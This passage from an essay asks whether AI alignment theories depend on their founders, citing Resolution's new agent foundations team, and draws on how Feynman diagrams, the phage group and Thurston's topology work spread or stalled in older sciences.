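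Nobody has run this experiment on the five theories either. Watanabe's theory would almost certainly continue without him, since statisticians and mathematicians in several countries compute λ for their own reasons and Murfet's group trained its own students. Its use in alignment is more fragile. Much of the staff, money and computing is moving to one organisation, Resolution, which starts with a single funder and includes the two people who did most to bring the theory into alignment. If Resolution lost interest, as MIRI did in agent foundations, the theorems and software would remain, but many of the people who apply them to large language models would need new jobs. They would probably find them more easily than MIRI's theorists did, because they can also run experiments on neural networks.

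Computational mechanics has experts who no longer depend on Crutchfield, and Simplex has its own leaders. Active inference is harder to judge. Friston's name is on a very large share of its main papers, so without him new work on the foundations might fall sharply, even as laboratories kept using the models. Work on causal influence diagrams would suffer considerably if Everitt left, but someone else who knows causal inference could continue it. Universal artificial intelligence may be the most exposed of the five. It has had books for two decades and has famous alumni, but Hutter is still central to it, and it passes the training test but not the others.

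The founder-dependent frameworks may soon provide a better test. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (Gillen, 2026) announced that Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen would work together at Resolution. They plan to build on condensation, study trust between agents and look for better foundations for game theory. They also want to continue the tradition that produced logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. They will recruit experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later.

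This gives several founders the salaries and colleagues they lacked. It also puts them in the same organisation as people who have already built a community around a difficult theory. It doesn't give them an academic field or many experiments. Gillen expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and is unsure how much AI will speed it up. If Garrabrant's new colleagues start rewriting his definitions, then the lack of research jobs was a large part of the problem. But the five researchers could also spend the next few years each working on their own theory.

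## How new methods spread or stalled in physics, biology and mathematics

It will take years to see whether Gillen's team changes anything for the theories its members founded, but we already know how similar cases in older sciences turned out. Physicists adopted a notation that at first only its inventor could use, two biologists' shared interest grew into a specialty, and mathematicians left a field while its leader was solving its main problems.

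### Feynman's private notation

In the 1940s physicists had a theory of how electrons and light interact, quantum electrodynamics, but could hardly calculate with it. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging any number of photons. Each extra photon makes a term in the calculation about 137 times smaller, so physicists hoped to keep the first few terms and ignore the rest. But the historian David Kaiser recounts in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) that even the first round of corrections ran to hundreds of terms, and that the calculations kept giving infinity.

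Richard Feynman drew a picture for each term. For example, an electron may emit a photon at point 1, meet an electromagnetic field at point 0 and reabsorb the photon at point 2. A physicist who knows the rules can read the formula off the picture:

e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2)

The electron's charge, *e*, appears once for each of the three places where lines meet, along with a factor D. B stands for an electron travelling between two points and C for a photon doing the same. The integral sums over all the points' possible positions.

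Feynman presented his diagrams in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania. He spoke late in the day, after Julian Schwinger had lectured for hours on a rival method that used no diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting him, others asked what the rules were, and nobody seemed to follow. Hans Bethe, a leading expert on the theory and Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, needed repeated coaching. Robert Marshak of Rochester had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. The diagrams then depended on their founder at least as much as infra-Bayesianism did in 2020.

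### Dyson's rules and the Princeton postdocs

Freeman Dyson, a graduate student at Cornell, talked with Feynman often that spring and drove across the country with him in the summer. He then went to a summer school where Schwinger was teaching, and by September he was the only person who had discussed both methods at length with their inventors. He proved that the two methods were equivalent to each other and to a third, by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga in Japan. He also derived the diagrams from first principles and gave step-by-step rules for drawing and translating them before Feynman had written an article about them. Years later, physicists still cited Dyson's two papers more often than Feynman's.

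Clear written rules were not enough to spread Feynman diagrams everywhere people read the *Physical Review*. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged increasingly long letters about why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. At the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody had trained with Dyson's circle, a student wanted to use the diagrams in his dissertation. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first converts, advised him to choose another topic or leave graduate school.

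Most people learned the diagrams from someone who already used them. Dyson had moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the new director, Robert Oppenheimer, was turning the physics group into a training centre. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Oppenheimer increased the number of postdoctoral theorists by 60% in one year. Their building was not ready, so Dyson and eleven other young theorists spent much of the autumn in one office, where he taught the others to calculate with the diagrams. After about two years at the Institute, they took teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

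Kaiser traced this spread through the 114 people who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton postdocs, or students and colleagues they had trained, wrote more than 80% of the articles. Dyson or someone he had taught trained the great majority of the authors, and all but two of the others had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80% of the authors were graduate students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, and established physicists rarely adopted them.

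These counts don't prove that personal teaching caused the spread. Departments that hired Princeton postdocs were probably livelier in other ways, and students who wanted to use the diagrams had good reason to seek out someone who knew how. The Soviet Union is a better test because the Cold War cut off contact for political reasons. Soviet physicists could still read the papers, but few used the diagrams until they began meeting Americans in person again in the mid-1950s. One small Soviet group did learn from print alone, but they mastered one way of calculating and not the more improvised uses that spread by personal contact.

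Physicists soon changed how they used Feynman diagrams. Feynman and Dyson had designed them for weak forces, where each extra exchange makes a term smaller. For electromagnetism the factor is about 1/137, but for nuclear forces it was between 7 and 57. With a factor of 10, successive terms grow from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so the later ones cannot be ignored. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951 not to believe any such nuclear calculation that used his diagrams. Yet more than half of the articles that used the diagrams up to 1954 were about nuclear topics. In these articles, physicists used them to classify reactions, compare effects or simply picture collisions, and each department developed its own style. In Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew's group later tried to use the diagrams to replace the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

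By the four tests for founder dependence, Feynman diagrams were independent of their founders within about five years. Outsiders published results, trained newcomers and changed the rules, and the number of users kept growing after both leaders left. By 1953 Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluid helium, and in the same year Fermi persuaded Dyson to change subjects too.

Young teachers who moved to other departments were decisive in spreading the method. Dyson's rules gave them something definite to teach, but the rules didn't reach Pennsylvania on their own. This supports the view that rewriting a hard theory does little to spread it unless the people who learn it go on to teach it.

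Physics had two advantages that a theory of agents lacks. First, experiments could check its calculations. At Princeton, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the diagrams to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism as 1.001147, in units where the simplest theory gives 1, which agreed very well with the latest measurements. Eight years later, other physicists found mistakes in their algebra that changed the fifth decimal place. Second, jobs were available. American universities were soon training new physicists at three times the pre-war rate, and the government was spending more than ten times as much on physics as before the war.

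### An epidemic of diagrams

Kaiser also worked with Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and others on *The power of a good idea* (2005), which fitted epidemic models to the number of authors using the diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The team went through the main journals page by page, because some authors cited Feynman without using the diagrams and others used them without citing him.

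Their preferred model divides physicists into those who might learn the diagrams (*S*), those who are still learning (*E*), those who use them (*I*) and sceptics (*Z*). In a community of *N* people, the number of users changes each year by

*p*β*SI*/*N* + ρ*EI*/*N* + ε*E* − μ*I*.

The first term counts people who start using the diagrams as soon as they meet a user. The second counts learners who start after further contact with users, and the third counts learners who start on their own. The last term subtracts people who stop using the diagrams.

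In the model's best fit to the American data, ε is about 0.2 a year, so a learner without further contact would take about five years to adopt the diagrams. If a tenth of the community already used them, contact with those users would cut this to under nine months. The exact figures are doubtful, but the model fits the American data better than versions without repeated contact.

Bettencourt and colleagues summarise each country by *R*₀, the number of people one user would convert over a career among colleagues who had not yet met the idea. Their simplest model, which has no learning period or sceptics, shows where it comes from. In the best American fit, each user at first converts about 0.53 people a year and stays active for about 22 years, so *R*₀ is about 12. The average estimates from all three models are:

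| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning period, no sceptics | 7 | 17 | 6 |
| With a learning period | 23 | 105 | 56 |
| With a learning period and sceptics (preferred) | 15 | 65 | 25 |

Japan comes first in every model. Tomonaga's colleagues already had similar methods, and in 1948 Japanese theorists founded a national group whose newsletter circulated new results quickly. The universities expanded tenfold from 1949, which let young physicists start groups around the country. In Moscow, the influential Lev Landau would not allow any discussion of the diagrams in his seminar and told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. Isolation and Landau's opposition both contributed to the Soviet delay.

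The values of *R*₀ are unreliable. They change several-fold from one model to another, and they depend on how long people go on using the diagrams, which can't be determined from six years of American data. Bettencourt and colleagues capped this period at 40 years, and the preferred model's best fit to the American data is at the cap. Lowering the cap to 20 years, with everything else unchanged, would reduce that fit's *R*₀ from about 18 to 9. The data also fit about as well if the sceptics eventually win, so the team restricted the search to cases where the diagrams win, as they did in reality.

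Despite these problems, we can still conclude that *R*₀ was large because users stayed for a long time, not because they converted people quickly. At 0.53 converts a year, users who left after one year would have replaced only about half their number, and the idea would have died out. Users had to stay for nearly two years just to replace themselves. This supports the argument about jobs, since few outsiders stayed with infra-Bayesianism for long.

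### The phage group

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, thought they might reveal what genes are, because a single particle can enter a bacterium and produce about 200 copies in half an hour. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was also studying phages. Luria later thought the two had probably been the only people interested in phages as a way to understand genes.

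*Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), gives figures for what followed:

| Period | Size of the group |
|---|---|
| 1940 | Delbrück and Luria |
| 1947 | 8 people at the first phage meeting |
| First ten summer courses, from 1945 | About 130 students, of whom at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists |
| All 26 summer courses | Well over 400 students |
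| Annual meetings from 1950 to 1981 | Hundreds of participants |

Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. Different results from two laboratories could mean that one had made a mistake or that their phages were different, so nobody could build on anyone else's measurements. Delbrück negotiated the "phage treaty", whose signatories agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. A newcomer who used one of the seven could compare a result with everyone else's without asking Delbrück what it meant.

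The next year he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, the first course had an entrance test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. The students ranged from young postdocs to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard. At least 23% of students in the first ten courses stayed in the field or close to it, roughly the share assumed in the growth model above. Some would probably have entered the field anyway, since they had chosen to spend a summer on phages.

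Delbrück was the main instructor for only the first three of the 26 courses, so most students learned mainly from other people. Maloy's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* traces a line of courses, starting in 1945, that have given generations of scientists hands-on experience.

Delbrück took a chair at the California Institute of Technology, and by 1953 about as many recruits had come to phage research from physics as from biology. Elie Wollman came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris to work with him, and many Americans later worked in Paris, which became the group's European centre. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the group as a model of how a specialty forms. He later built a general theory from this case, in which a successful group cannot stay at one institution because its students succeed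 and leave. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, most groups don't reach that stage, and the ones that do have a research programme to hold them together.

In the early 1950s Delbrück moved from phages to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends towards light, which allows a rough comparison between two subjects with the same founder. He gathered a group around the fungus too, and from 1965 he organised eight workshops of about two months each, which drew more than 100 people. But he led or took part in every workshop, and *Phycomyces* never became nearly as important to biology as phages. Colleagues often credited the phage group's success to his charm and energy, but these were not enough to make *Phycomyces* as important. Phages may have been a better choice because they helped biologists find out what genes are made of.

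The treaty probably did the most to make phage research independent of its founder, because it allowed researchers who didn't know each other to combine their results. The course then trained more of these researchers. Agent theorists could likewise agree on a few standard problems and definitions, but they would still lack an experiment that produces results within a day.

They would also lack backers like Delbrück's. His first phage work at Caltech, in 1938, was part of a project on viruses and cancer, and a national health charity later supported his research there, as *The paradox of the phage group* (2010) describes. In 1946 he had offers of senior posts from Caltech, Cold Spring Harbor, Illinois and Manchester. A health charity might want to understand viruses even if it didn't believe that phages would explain the gene.

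The exchanges between Caltech, Cold Spring Harbor and Paris fit a wider pattern. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) mapped who wrote papers with whom in eight scientific fields, from their beginnings to maturity. As the fields developed, small separate groups of co-authors gave way to one large connected network. But all eight fields matured, so the maps can't show whether the connections caused the growth or resulted from it.

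### How Thurston emptied a field

A foliation fills a space with layers that never cross, like the pages of a closed book. Not every space allows this. Parallel circles can cover the surface of a doughnut, but on a sphere they shrink to points at the poles. We can tell these surfaces apart by drawing a grid on each and calculating corners minus edges plus faces. A cube, which counts as a sphere for this purpose, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, while a three-by-three grid on a doughnut gives 9 − 18 + 9 = 0.

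William Thurston proved in 1976 that a closed space of any dimension has a foliation with layers one dimension lower than the space exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. He had entered the subject as a graduate student a few years earlier. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) recounts that his first published note on foliations, in 1972, settled two open problems, and that three papers with further breakthroughs followed two years later.

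Mathematicians then began to leave the study of foliations. Thurston recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that within a couple of years people were advising each other not to go into the field because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped choosing foliations, and before long he moved to other subjects.

Thurston thought mathematicians left foliation theory for two reasons, even though good questions remained. First, his papers relied on background that was in no textbook, and they included hints that most readers found mysterious, such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation". Second, he had assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves. They also needed some theorems left to prove, because their careers depended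 on credit for theorems.

His view has some independent support. In the introduction to the 1976 paper, he called for further work using his predecessors' more geometrical methods, because his own made the foliations hard to picture. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) describes a much later result by Gaël Meigniez. By a 1965 theorem, every foliation of many three-dimensional spaces includes a layer of finite extent. Meigniez showed that nothing similar holds in four or more dimensions, where every space that passes the count has a foliation whose layers each come arbitrarily close to every point. Interesting theorems therefore remained, but they may have been harder than the ones Thurston had proved, and a student with four years to finish a doctorate could sensibly have chosen another field.

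Thurston's presence in foliations severely deterred other mathematicians, although Azoulay and colleagues had suggested that stars might deter outsiders less in pure mathematics than in medicine. Thurston hadn't blocked anyone's papers or grants. He observed that most mathematicians dislike being lonely and struggle to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who share their interest, so each mathematician who left the field may have encouraged others to leave.

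### What he did differently the second time

Thurston next studied three-dimensional spaces that can curve back on themselves. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and proved this for a large class of them. Few topologists then knew the geometry he used, so the subject was at least as hard to enter as foliations had been.

This time he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. He wrote notes for his graduate course and sent them out every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many groups ran seminars on them, and typically told him the notes were beautiful but one section had taken three weeks to work out. At a workshop in 1980, he found he could explain some steps to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, while for other steps it was the reverse. Nobody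 there had the background to follow certain parts in under an hour.

Thurston was also slow to publish theorems he knew how to prove, which left room for others to earn credit. Other mathematicians found their own proofs of his main theorem and developed useful new concepts in the process. Thurston doubted that anyone would prove the full conjecture by extending his argument, and he was right. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 by a quite different method, which Richard Hamilton had begun.

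The contrast between the two subjects is unusually informative because the same founder, with the same ability, worked on both in roughly the same period. It supports the idea that founders should hand out good problems and teach others how to attack them, even if they could solve the problems faster alone. But the evidence is Thurston's own account, written years later, and he changed several things at once. He was also more famous by the time he worked on the second subject, and specialists in several neighbouring fields had reasons to care about the answer.

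Mathematicians also had the advantage of an agreed standard of proof, which money can't buy. A stranger who proved a theorem about three-dimensional spaces got credit for it, whatever Thurston thought of the approach. He described this standard as more social than formal. Experts knew that some published theorems were false, and newcomers learned which ones by asking around. So even in mathematics people needed contact with the community, but they could get it from almost any competent member.

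Thurston also had regrets about the second subject. He thought he had done too little to promote the field or the careers of the excellent people in it, and he had drifted away as it developed. But he believed some of this was unavoidable. He wrote that a founder who wants to turn a line of research over to others has to let go and stop thinking about it very hard.
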